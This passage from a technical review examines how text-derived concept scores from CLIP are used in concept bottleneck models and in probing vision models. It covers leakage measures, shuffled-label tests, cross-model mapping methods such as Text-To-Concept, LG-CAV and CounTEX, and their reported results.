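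The original version requires someone to label every concept in every training image. Text-derived directions avoid that cost:

1. A language model lists the visible features of each class.
2. CLIP scores every image for each phrase.
3. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compare several such models in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* One of them, LaBo, uses the CLIP scores directly, while the label-free concept bottleneck model trains a layer on top of an image network to reproduce them. Other bottlenecks start from unnamed sparse features and name them afterwards. Of the 29 concept-based models that Kazmierczak and colleagues list, 28 use CLIP.

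### The same class with and without a part

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether a high score means that the concept is in the image. They paired classes with parts, such as tiger cats with "tail", and compared CLIP's average score for the part in three groups of images: the class with the part visible, the same class without it, and a different class that never has it. The scores below are cosines multiplied by 100.

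| Images | Part visible | Same class, part absent | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| Monuments (MonumAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the part had the higher average score, so chance would give 0.50. Each dataset had only nine or ten combinations of class and part, so a rate of 0.40 may not differ from chance either.

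On birds, changing the species lowered the score by 2.88, while removing the part raised it by 0.03. The score therefore depended on the species and hardly at all on whether the part was present. The comparison with a different class was easy, though, because it compared tiger cats with gondolas for "tail" and flies with strawberries for "wing". Comparing tiger cats with an animal that has no tail would have been more informative.

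The result also depends on how Kazmierczak and colleagues decided that a part was absent. MonumAI comes with annotations of architectural features, and for ImageNet they used outlines of object parts from the PartImageNet++ dataset. CUB has no annotations of where the concepts are, so they used Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around image regions matching a phrase.

This is a serious weakness in the bird results. The concepts included "brown or grayish body" for whip-poor-wills and "white belly" for golden-winged warblers, which nearly every photo of those species should show. Debole and colleagues found that Grounding DINO detected about 90% of the concepts present in CUB images. If 98% of a species' photos show its body colour, a detector with that recall would miss the colour in about 10% of the photos, while only 2% would actually lack it. About five in six of the photos labelled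 "absent" would then be detector mistakes. Two groups that both show the concept should have equal averages and a failure rate of 0.50, which is what the test found. The bird result is therefore the least reliable, though it is the most striking, and the results for monuments and ImageNet objects are better evidence.

Those results have a different problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the part include many more close-ups, which tend to raise the score. A cat's tail is often out of the frame because the camera is close to the cat, so the closer view could cancel out a small effect of the missing tail. Editing the tail out of the same photo would separate the two effects.

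Caption presence bias probably explains the weak effect, because captions rarely mention ordinary parts such as a cat's tail. The embedding of a word like "tail" may mostly reflect the things the word usually appears with, as in concept association bias.

### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues also tried to remove the part of the score that comes from context, with a method called CHILI. It uses the fact that the image embedding is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each layer l, attention head h and image patch i. The dot product with a text embedding T is linear, so each contribution has its own share A of the score:

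$$S(I,T)=\sum_{l,h,i}A_{i,l,h}(T)+\epsilon$$

The remainder ε comes from the model's other components. CHILI then works as follows:

1. It smooths each head's map of contributions, which removes isolated patches with extreme values. These patches tend to store information about the whole image, so their position means little.
2. On training images with known outlines, it measures how well the patches where a head contributes more than average overlap with the concept.
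3. It gives each head a weight w between 0 and 1 that increases with the overlap.
4. It assigns a share w of the head's contribution to the object and the remaining 1 − w to the context.

Suppose two heads contribute 0.06 and 0.10 to the score for "tail", with object weights of 0.75 and 0.20. The object score is 0.045 + 0.020 = 0.065. The context score uses the remaining weights, 0.25 and 0.80, and is 0.015 + 0.080 = 0.095. The bottleneck uses only the object score.

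The improvement was small. The chance that an image with the part outscored an image of the same class without it rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on monuments, from 0.50 to 0.60 on ImageNet and from 0.49 to 0.53 on birds. One reason may be that each head has the same weight for every image and concept. A head that usually responds to the named part still counts as evidence for the object when the part is missing and the head is responding to something else. CHILI also needs outlines of the concepts, which removes much of the advantage of working from words.

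Using the object scores lowered the bottleneck's accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points on birds, 0.33 on monuments and 0.75 on ImageNet. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that signals from the object dominate the decisions on birds. But the object scores barely detect the named parts, so a classifier that identifies species almost as well with them is probably using other information in the scores.

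### Leakage, inaccuracy and natural correlation

Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information that helps predict the label but is not part of the concept's meaning. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies faces as male or female. If its score for "young" also reflects the name of a basketball team in the picture, the score can help predict the label for reasons unrelated to age.

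Leakage is different from inaccuracy. The table compares four possible "tail" scores for photos of two hypothetical, equally common bird species, A and B. The tail is visible in 80% of the photos of A and 20% of the photos of B. Information is in bits, and one bit is enough to identify the species.

| "Tail" score | Correct about the tail | Information about the species | Information beyond the true label |
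|---|---|---|---|
| The true label | 100% | 0.28 | 0 |
| The true label, randomly flipped in 20% of photos | 80% | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Yes" for every A, "no" for every B | 80% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Follows the species in 80% of photos, whether or not the tail is visible | 68% | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The randomly flipped label and the score that only gives the species are equally accurate about the tail, so measuring detection accuracy would not distinguish them. But only the species score leaks, while the flipped label is just inaccurate.

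The true label also provides 0.28 bits about the species, because the tail is visible more often in photos of A. A faithful score should have this natural correlation too. Similarly, if bald people in a dataset are more likely to have beards, faithful scores for "bald" and "beard" will be correlated. Only correlation beyond that of the true labels counts as leakage between concepts.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, subtract the natural correlation directly. For a true concept c, a predicted concept ĉ and a label y, their measure of leakage about the label is

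$$\text{CTL}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c;y)-I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, here one bit. The measure gives 0.72 for the score that reports the species and 0 for the randomly flipped label. But it also gives 0 for the score in the last row, which contains the right amount of information about the species but gets it from the wrong source. This is the kind of error that Kazmierczak and colleagues were looking for, a score that depends on the class and not on the part.

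Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a measure that does detect it, the information that the predicted concepts add once the true ones are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

In practice, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare their average log losses. They tested the measure on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as leakage fell, most consistently with XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values aren't reliable.

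Both measures require true concept labels, so an analyst who uses text-derived probes because no labels exist must still label some images to check the probes for leakage.

### Measuring leakage across a whole bottleneck

Debole and colleagues measure leakage for all the concepts together. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train a linear classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ predicted ones. The difference between their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, is

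$$\text{gap}_\ell=F_1^{\text{pred}}(\ell)-F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

If the predicted concepts contain only what their names mean, the least relevant ones should be as useless as their true labels. The overall measure is

$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0),\qquad Z=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

Suppose there are three concepts. The F1 scores from the true concepts are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and those from the predicted concepts are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0, which add up to 0.35. The true scores average 0.667, so Z is 0.333, kZ is 1, and LEAK is 0.35 / 1 = 0.35. The scores from the true concepts fall short of a perfect F1 by 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, or 1.00 in total, so the gains from using the predicted concepts equal 35% of the shortfall.

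Debole and colleagues applied this to five models on three tasks. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the label is whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains faces with 39 concepts, and the label is the person's gender. CUB has 112 concepts and 200 bird species. All the models used the datasets' own concept lists.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes: AUC | Shapes: LEAK | Faces: AUC | Faces: LEAK | Birds: AUC | Birds: LEAK |
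|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset annotations | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CLIP scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CLIP scores reproduced by a trained layer (label-free) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Answers from LLaVA-Phi3, a small image-and-text model | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

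The AUC columns should give the chance that an image with a concept outscores one without it, averaged over concepts. But many values are far below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that images without the concept usually score higher, and that reversing the scores would give 0.75. Such reversed scores seem unlikely for so many models. LLaVA-Phi3's bird labels were 92% precise, yet the model trained on them has an AUC of 0.43. The values may be on a different scale from an ordinary AUC, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the values themselves.

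The label-free model on Shapes3d is the clearest example of a model predicting the label well despite inaccurate concepts. Its label F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the model trained on the dataset's annotations, but its concepts were far less accurate and its LEAK was 0.64.

On faces, every model reached an F1 of at least 0.95. Even the model trained on human annotations had a LEAK of 0.41, so leakage is not specific to text-derived scores. Each question to LLaVA-Phi3 started with "This is an image of" and the name of the image's class, so it could use the person's gender when deciding whether the face had a moustache. This may explain its value of 0.99.

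A low LEAK doesn't show that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. On birds, the label-free model had some of the least accurate concepts, yet its F1 for the species was 0.68, almost as high as the 0.69 of the model trained on annotations. The LEAK values on birds are still near zero because LEAK counts only the information that the true concepts lack, and the 112 true concepts are enough to identify the species.

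LEAK can also be too high. The annotation for "big lips" is yes or no, but the model's score is continuous. A score that measured lip size precisely might predict gender better than the annotation does, and LEAK would count the difference as leakage even though the extra information is only about lips. "Big lips" was one of the two concepts that seemed to add the most leakage in the model trained on human annotations.

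### Accurate labels from meaningless concepts

If a bottleneck has enough concepts, a linear layer can undo it completely. Suppose that an image embedding has two coordinates, x and y, and that the correct class depends only on x. Two randomly chosen directions give the scores

a<sub>1</sub> = 2x + y and a<sub>2</sub> = x + y.

Subtracting the second from the first recovers x exactly, whatever the two scores are called. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the general version. Let φ be the image features, W the weights of an ordinary classifier and W<sub>C</sub> the matrix of concept directions. If there are enough concepts, there is a final layer W<sub>F</sub> for which

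$$W_F W_C\,\varphi \approx W\varphi$$

even when the concept directions are random. When W<sub>C</sub> has at least as many independent rows as the features have coordinates, the match can be exact. The bottleneck then has no effect on accuracy, and the "reasons" for a prediction are arbitrary combinations of the original coordinates.

Published concept lists contain names that can't describe a picture. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse" among concepts for classifying birds. CLIP still scores each phrase, and the score contains information about the image. Debole and colleagues also got lower accuracy with the 112 expert concepts than the original papers reported with longer lists. They suspect that a longer list preserves more information about the label whether or not its concepts are meaningful.

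Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by shuffling the concept labels across the training images and retraining the models. An image of a bicycle might get the labels of an image of a whale, so the labels no longer contained any information about the image or its class. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. Swapping only the names of the scores would not have tested this, because the final layer receives only numbers and its accuracy would stay the same.

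On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the label-free bottleneck scored 0.653 with shuffled labels and 0.648 with the correct ones. Bottlenecks that pass only yes-or-no values to the final layer fell to 0.010, the level of guessing. A model that uses a Gaussian distribution to represent correlations between concepts scored 0.050. The label-free model had 892 concepts on this task, more than the 512 or 768 coordinates of a typical CLIP embedding, so its final layer had enough inputs to recover the original features.

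The shuffled result shows that high accuracy is not evidence of meaningful concepts, because the accuracy is the same without them. The scores of a normally trained label-free model may still be meaningful. When Park trained the model on the correct labels, its scores ranked images with a concept above images without it 89% of the time. Park also had to switch off the label-free method's usual quality filter, which would have removed every shuffled concept. The "correct" labels for CIFAR-100 come from CLIP, so the experiment tests for leakage but not for whether CLIP gives high scores to absent concepts.

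Interventions, in which users correct a model's concept scores, provide further evidence. When corrections to 50 concepts were simulated using the correct labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.868 to 0.893 for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck but fell from 0.867 to 0.778 for the label-free one. Corrections should not make a model less accurate if it uses the concepts for what they mean. However, a correction in the label-free model replaces a continuous score with the average for "present" or "absent", which also discards legitimate differences of degree. The shuffling test doesn't have this problem.

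### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are almost never complete. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles from a list that lacks "scales", however well it detects the other concepts. When a list omits something the label depends on, the model must either lose accuracy or get the missing information some other way.

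Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and the information about each concept stays in a component that changes when a user corrects that concept. To encourage both properties, training adds a second loss that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. The model then has to use the true concepts and rely on the extra information only for what they don't cover.

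The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. One model has no extra information, and the other has 500 additional activations without names.

| | Without extra activations | With 500 extra activations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The model with extra activations also gained more from interventions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, versus 4.5 for two models without extra activations that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

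This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent users from correcting a model. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage sometimes does prevent it, and that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections when the concept list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga also agrees that shortcuts, such as relying on a background that happens to correlate with the label, are a legitimate concern, but says they affect neural networks in general.

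The comparison of weights is less convincing. The five largest weights can be the same while hundreds of smaller ones together have more influence, and the 26-point difference in accuracy shows that the extra activations change many predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage explains no more and is less accurate. That is a strong argument for someone choosing a classifier, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know why a particular prediction was made, because a less accurate model whose predictions depend only on its concepts is easier to check.

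The experiment also differs from a CLIP-based bottleneck in that people supplied its concept labels and the extra information had its own activations. In a CLIP-based bottleneck, the extra information is inside the named scores, so the "long tail" score can contribute to a prediction when there is no tail. The defence therefore supports giving a model a separate, unnamed channel, whose influence a user can measure by switching it off. It gives much less support to scores that mix the concept with other information.

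### Detectors, penalties and hard labels

Detectors address the problem of absent concepts most directly. Grounding DINO and the similar detector OWLv2 have to find a region that matches the phrase, rather than score the whole image. The model VLG-CBM trains its concept layer on Grounding DINO's labels. It can also add crops of the detected regions to the training images, so that the layer relies less on the background.

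Debole and colleagues compared the labels from each source with the datasets' own annotations. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts that the model reports.

| | Birds: precision | Birds: recall | Faces: precision | Faces: recall | Shapes: precision | Shapes: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
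| Grounding DINO | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The CLIP labels come from classifiers trained on CLIP's output, so they don't directly measure text-derived scores. Grounding DINO was far better on birds but slightly worse on faces, where concepts such as "young" and "attractive" don't correspond to a region it could locate. Debole and colleagues suggest that Shapes3d was hard because its synthetic scenes are unlike the models' training data. They did not test larger image-and-text models, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones could annotate.

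Detector labels can also leak. Shi and colleagues use OWLv2 to check each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. If "long tail" is on the list for magpies but not for squirrels, every squirrel is labeled as having no long tail, so the label partly records the class. Checking every image for every concept would avoid this but take much more computation. The concept layer also learns from the embedding of the whole image, so it can still learn to predict a detector's label from the surroundings.

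Shi and colleagues remove the final layer so that it can't undo the bottleneck. Their model computes concept scores for both the image and the class name, multiplies them concept by concept, and adds up only the largest few products. Using five concepts per prediction, it averaged 71.1% on four benchmarks, 2.5 percentage points more than VLG-CBM. A few random directions can't reproduce a whole embedding, so the limit keeps the model from scoring well with meaningless concepts. It would not prevent leakage if a single score had come to encode the class during training.

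Leakage penalties instead change how the model is trained. Moreau and colleagues classify news articles from a photo and an abstract, and add to the loss the squared difference between the information that the predicted and reference concepts contain about the label. Because the difference is squared, the loss penalizes predicted concepts for containing either more or less of this information than the reference concepts. In their preliminary analysis, the concepts that the model detected poorly leaked the most, and leakage about the label tended to occur together with leakage between concepts. They report that the full method best balances accuracy, concept detection and leakage among the approaches they compared.

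The penalty is only as reliable as its reference scores, which are themselves similarities, from CLIP for the photo and from a text model for the abstract. If CLIP gives "stadium" a high score on every sports photo, the penalty treats that association as part of what "stadium" means. The penalty also considers one concept at a time, so it can miss information that is only present in a combination of scores.

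Hard labels pass only "present" or "absent" to the final layer, which removes the small differences in score that a label-free model can exploit. How much accuracy this loses depends on the task. In Park's tests on frozen CLIP embeddings, an ordinary hard bottleneck matched the label-free model on CIFAR-10 but scored 0.620 on CIFAR-100, where the label-free model scored 0.648. Park's own model, which also uses hard labels, reached 0.655. It groups images by typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates those that usually go with it. With human-labelled concepts on CUB, five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard bottleneck.

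Leakage can still occur with hard labels. Seven yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 100 classes its own code, and Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts still leaked, though less than continuous ones. Hard labels also don't correct false scores. If CLIP scores "tail" highly on every cat, rounding the score to "present" makes the error look more certain. An analyst who uses any of these remedies should still hand-label some images of the same class with and without the concept, and check that the scores differ between the two groups.

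## Text directions in vision models trained without language

A vision model trained only on images has no text encoder, so its embeddings can't be compared directly with words. ResNet-50 turns a photo into 2,048 numbers, a typical CLIP text encoder turns "striped" into 512, and the two sets of coordinates don't correspond. But CLIP's image encoder, which shares an embedding space with its text encoder, can process the same photos as ResNet-50. With enough pairs of embeddings from the two image models, it is possible to learn a mapping between their spaces.

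### Mapping the vision model into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran ImageNet's training photos through a vision model and through CLIP's image encoder. Write z for the vision model's embedding of a photo and y for CLIP's. They fitted a matrix A and a vector b that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Az_i+b-y_i\rVert^2$$

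A linear map Az + b takes the vision model's embedding z of an image into CLIP's embedding space. Fitting the map requires no labels, and about a fifth of the photos was enough. The image's score for "striped" is the cosine between Az + b and CLIP's text embedding t for "striped". The map was kept linear so that it would change the content of the embeddings as little as possible.

Some algebra shows what kind of probe this is. The dot product with the text embedding is

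$$t\cdot(Az+b)=(A^\top t)\cdot z+t\cdot b$$

so A<sup>⊤</sup>t is a direction in the vision model's own space. Least squares fits each direction of y separately, which means that no other linear function of z comes closer, on the training photos, to CLIP's own dot products with t. Text-To-Concept therefore amounts to training a linear probe for every possible phrase at once, with CLIP's scores in place of human labels. (The cosine also divides by the length of Az + b, which can change the ranking of images somewhat.)

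Moayeri and colleagues tested models with about 25 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet. On a task with 17 broad categories, self-supervised vision transformers, which learn without labels, reached 85% zero-shot accuracy. In a few tests, a mapped model beat the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the class directions. But most models recognised digits barely better than chance, probably because digits do little to help tell ImageNet photos apart.

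Results for colour depended on the test. Most of the mapped models beat CLIP at naming the colours of 11 plain swatches, one per colour. But on RIVAL10, a set of photos with 28 annotated attributes, colours were the least reliable attributes and parts of objects the most reliable. This may be because a photo's score covers the whole picture, including the background, while a swatch has only one colour. Moayeri and colleagues show an error that fits this explanation. A classifier built on the attribute scores mistook a truck for a ship, mainly because of "blue", in a photo with a lot of blue sky.

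That classifier was a concept bottleneck built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and used CLIP only for the concept directions. A linear layer on the 28 scores identified the ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear layer on the true attributes. Some of this accuracy could come from leakage, as in bottlenecks that use CLIP's image encoder.

The training objective affects which concepts the map preserves. Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map to classify ImageNet photos by their class names, rather than to predict CLIP's embeddings. Zero-shot accuracy rose by about 5% on tasks related to ImageNet but fell by about 11% on others, such as recognising textures and hair colour. A map trained this way can discard information that doesn't help separate the training classes.

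### Mapping words into the vision model's space

*TextCAVs*, by Nicolson and colleagues, maps in the other direction, from CLIP's space to the vision model's. Moayeri and colleagues had found this direction less effective for scoring images, possibly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than those of most models they studied.

The two maps can produce different directions even when both fit perfectly. In the earlier example, the model's first activation equals stripes plus contrast, and its second equals contrast alone. If CLIP has one coordinate for stripes and one for contrast, the forward map must subtract the second activation from the first to predict the stripes coordinate, which gives the direction (1, −1). The reverse map predicts how the activations change when stripes increase, which gives (1, 0). The forward map therefore produces a detector for the concept, while the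 reverse map is better suited to testing how the concept affects the model's output.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, write out objectives for training both maps. Their method is called CounTEX. With P for the map into CLIP's space and Q for the map back, the combined loss is

$$\lVert P(z)-y\rVert^2+\lVert Q(y)-z\rVert^2+\lVert Q(P(z))-z\rVert^2$$

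averaged over images. The last term, the cycle loss, penalises changes to an embedding that makes the round trip. Without it, the classifier's prediction might change before anyone had added a concept. Nicolson and colleagues also combine reconstruction and cycle losses, but their maps are linear, while P and Q in CounTEX are small nonlinear networks.

Once they have the maps, Nicolson and colleagues turn a sentence into a direction and take its dot product with the gradient of a class output. If the rest of the classifier is linear, this gradient is the same for every image, so they can measure the model's sensitivity to a new sentence without any images.

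Nicolson and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to detect four conditions, or their absence, in chest X-rays. Their concepts were 5,000 random sentences from radiologists' reports. Some of the top-ranked sentences clearly matched the condition, such as "increasing atelectasis" (a collapsed lung), but others did not, such as one about a fractured wire in the breastbone. They say a surprising sentence could rank highly because the classifier is sensitive to it, because the map is wrong, or because the gradient is noisy. Only the first is of interest, and the ranking doesn't show which one applies.

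To test whether the rankings could expose a fault, the researchers trained a second classifier on data that excluded every patient with atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube. The number of the 50 top-ranked sentences for atelectasis that mentioned support devices rose from 13 to 44. This is better evidence than a list that looks plausible, because the researchers had created the bias and knew which sentences should move up. It shows that a large group of sentences can reveal a strong bias, though a single sentence could still be there by mistake.

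CounTEX estimates how much of each concept it would take to change a classifier's prediction. The direction for "striped" is the embedding of "a photo of striped object" minus that of "a photo of object", so any offset shared by all texts cancels. The method adds a weighted sum of such directions to an image's embedding in CLIP's space, maps the result back to the classifier's space, and adjusts the weights until the classifier predicts a chosen class. Penalties keep the change small and limit the number of concepts involved.

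Kim, Oh and colleagues compared the weights with lists of attributes that distinguish the two classes. A score of 1 means every attribute of the target class gets a higher weight than every attribute of the original class, and a score of 0.5 is the level expected by chance.

| Classifier | Animals: text | Animals: images | Birds: text | Birds: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on CLIP | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
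| ResNet-18 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Text-derived directions did better in every case. The classifier in the first row needs no map, and its higher scores for text suggest that mapping reduces accuracy somewhat, although the classifiers differ in other ways too. The scores are a fair measure only if a classifier relies on the attributes that really distinguish the classes. If it relies on the background instead, a faithful explanation could score badly.

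The image-derived directions were also a weak reference because they came from Google image search results. In a separate check, Kim, Oh and colleagues trained two "stripe" directions on different random selections of 30 images per set, and the cosine between the two directions was only 0.73. If the directions had independent errors of equal size, even a perfect text-derived direction would have a cosine of only about 0.85 with either of them. Low agreement between text and images can therefore come from using too few images.

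### Copying CLIP's scores for one concept

A third method needs no map between the spaces. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, have CLIP score a pool of photos for a phrase, then train a direction v in the vision model's space to reproduce the scores. If s<sub>i</sub> is CLIP's cosine for photo i, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\cos(v,z_i)-s_i\right)^2$$

The pool contains the 500 photos with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase and the 500 with the lowest. By the algebra above, Text-To-Concept does something very similar for all phrases at once, so the methods differ mainly in which photos they use and how they treat the scale of the scores.

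The scale of CLIP's scores turned out to matter a great deal, because v has to match their level as well as their order, and CLIP's cosines can have a different mean and spread from the vision model's. Huang and colleagues therefore shift and rescale CLIP's scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the cosines between photos in the vision model. Suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the vision model's cosines have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.30 then becomes 0.70, and a score of 0.20 becomes 0.50.

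The directions were tested on 468 visual concepts from the Broden dataset. The figures are the percentage of held-out images that each method correctly classified as having or lacking the concept. Guessing would get 50%.

| Source of the direction | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 labelled images | 68.9 | 71.3 | 65.4 |
| Text-To-Concept | 70.0 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| 20 labelled images and CLIP's raw scores | 67.2 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
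| The same, with rescaled scores | 74.9 | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Full LG-CAV | 77.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 |

The full version also averages several prompts and gives more weight to photos whose similarity to the labelled examples is stable. The method can work from text alone, but the directions in this test also learned from ten images with the concept and ten without it. The table shows that CLIP's scores help when labelled images are scarce, but the test didn't measure how accurate an LG-CAV direction derived from text alone is, or whether it could match a direction trained on hundreds of images.

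The comparison with Text-To-Concept may also be less direct than it seems, because Huang and colleagues describe that method as mapping CLIP's features into the vision model's space. Moayeri and colleagues considered this reverse map less effective.

Huang and colleagues also trained directions without labelled images for descriptions of 40 ImageNet classes. For each description, they took the 50 test photos that CLIP scored as the best matches. Between 73 and 86% of these were among the 100 photos that scored highest on the new direction, compared with about 5% for a random direction. The new directions therefore reproduce CLIP's matches well, but this result doesn't show that those matches were correct.

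They then took directions from phrases of the form "a photo of" one class, "not" another, and used them to reweight the training photos and retrain the classifier's last layer. This raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.8 to 70.3%. CLIP handles negation so badly that the directions probably didn't exclude the second class, so the gain in accuracy is no evidence that the directions matched the phrases' meaning.

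### Where errors enter

For the forward map, let r = y − (Az + b) be the part of CLIP's embedding that the map fails to predict. The score of an image for a phrase is then

$$t\cdot(Az+b)=t\cdot y-t\cdot r$$

The term t · y is CLIP's score for the concept, and it may be wrong. If CLIP scores "tail" highly for every cat, the fitted direction will tend to detect cats. The choice of image-text model therefore matters, though a stronger model doesn't always produce better directions. LG-CAV's accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 77.5% to 79.9% when Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with EVA-CLIP, an improved variant, but it also rose to 78.2% with a smaller CLIP model.

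The term t · r is the error of the map. This error is usually summarized by R², the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the map predicts. Moayeri and colleagues report R² above 0.6 for many pairs of models. But R² can be high even when the map fails completely on one concept. Suppose CLIP's embeddings have a variance of 99 along directions for object categories and 1 along "red". If the map predicts 80% of the variation in categories and none of the variation in redness, R² is still 0.79. This is a realistic worry because of caption presence bias, which means that CLIP's image embeddings vary little along concepts that captions rarely mention.

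An analyst can instead compute R² for the phrase itself:

$$R_t^2=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(t\cdot r)}{\operatorname{Var}(t\cdot y)}$$

This measure needs only unlabelled photos, and in the example it would be zero for "red". A high value shows only that the direction agrees with CLIP, so it doesn't replace a test on labelled images. Averages over concepts, like averages over coordinates, can hide poor individual results. In the RIVAL10 test, the chance that an image with an attribute outscored one without it averaged 0.80 across attributes, but was below 0.75 for more than a quarter of them.

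Kim, Oh and colleagues measured their maps' error relative to the size of the embeddings. For ResNet-50, the error was 0.22 mapping into CLIP's space and 0.23 mapping back. For ResNet-18, it was 0.25 and 0.33. They compared these errors with the difference between two photos of the same class, which was between 0.68 and 0.77. This is a weak test of whether the maps preserve fine details, since adding stripes to a shirt might change the embedding by less than the map's error.

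The error in mapping from CLIP's space back to the vision model's also limits what words can reveal about the vision model. A feature that CLIP's embeddings can't predict has no counterpart in CLIP's space, so no phrase can identify it. The forward map also drops such a feature, unless it helps predict something that CLIP does represent. If a classifier relied on an unusual texture that CLIP ignores, an audit with thousands of phrases could miss it and still return a list of plausible concepts.

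### What is visible and what drives the prediction

Even a perfect map would not explain a classifier's decision. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) argue that aligning the embedding of a whole image with text describes what the image shows, not what led to the prediction. In their leading example, a classifier correctly recognises a cat among cushions, but Text-To-Concept gives "cushions" as the explanation.

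The algebra supports the objection, because the direction A<sup>⊤</sup>t depends on the image encoder and on CLIP but not on the classifier's final layer. Two classifiers with the same encoder would get the same description of a photo even if one detected cats and the other detected furniture.

Their alternative, TEXTER, selects the relevant features before it translates anything:

1. It estimates how much each feature in the classifier's embedding contributes to the predicted class, and keeps the top six.
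2. It generates an artificial image that activates those six features strongly.
3. It runs this image through the classifier's encoder and the forward map into CLIP's space.
4. It compares the result with about 130 candidate phrases written by a language model and an image-and-text model, and returns the three closest.

For the cat, the result is "whisker spots". The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few learned features. In one vision transformer, the classifier assigned the artificial images to the original class 99% of the time with the autoencoder and 11% without it. For ResNet-50, the rates were 83% with it and 92% without it.

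The design of the main evaluation favours TEXTER because it measures how well the phrases match TEXTER's own artificial images. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photos, Text-To-Concept scored best on all five classifiers. Each method did best at describing the kind of image it takes as input, so neither result shows which explanation is more faithful.

In a more informative test, Yamauchi and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the regions each phrase refers to, then either deleted those regions from the photo step by step or inserted them into a blank image. If a phrase names what the classifier relies on, the class score should fall quickly when its region is deleted and rise quickly when it is inserted.

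| | ResNet-50: insertion (higher is better) | ResNet-50: deletion (lower is better) | DINO ResNet-50: insertion | DINO ResNet-50: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
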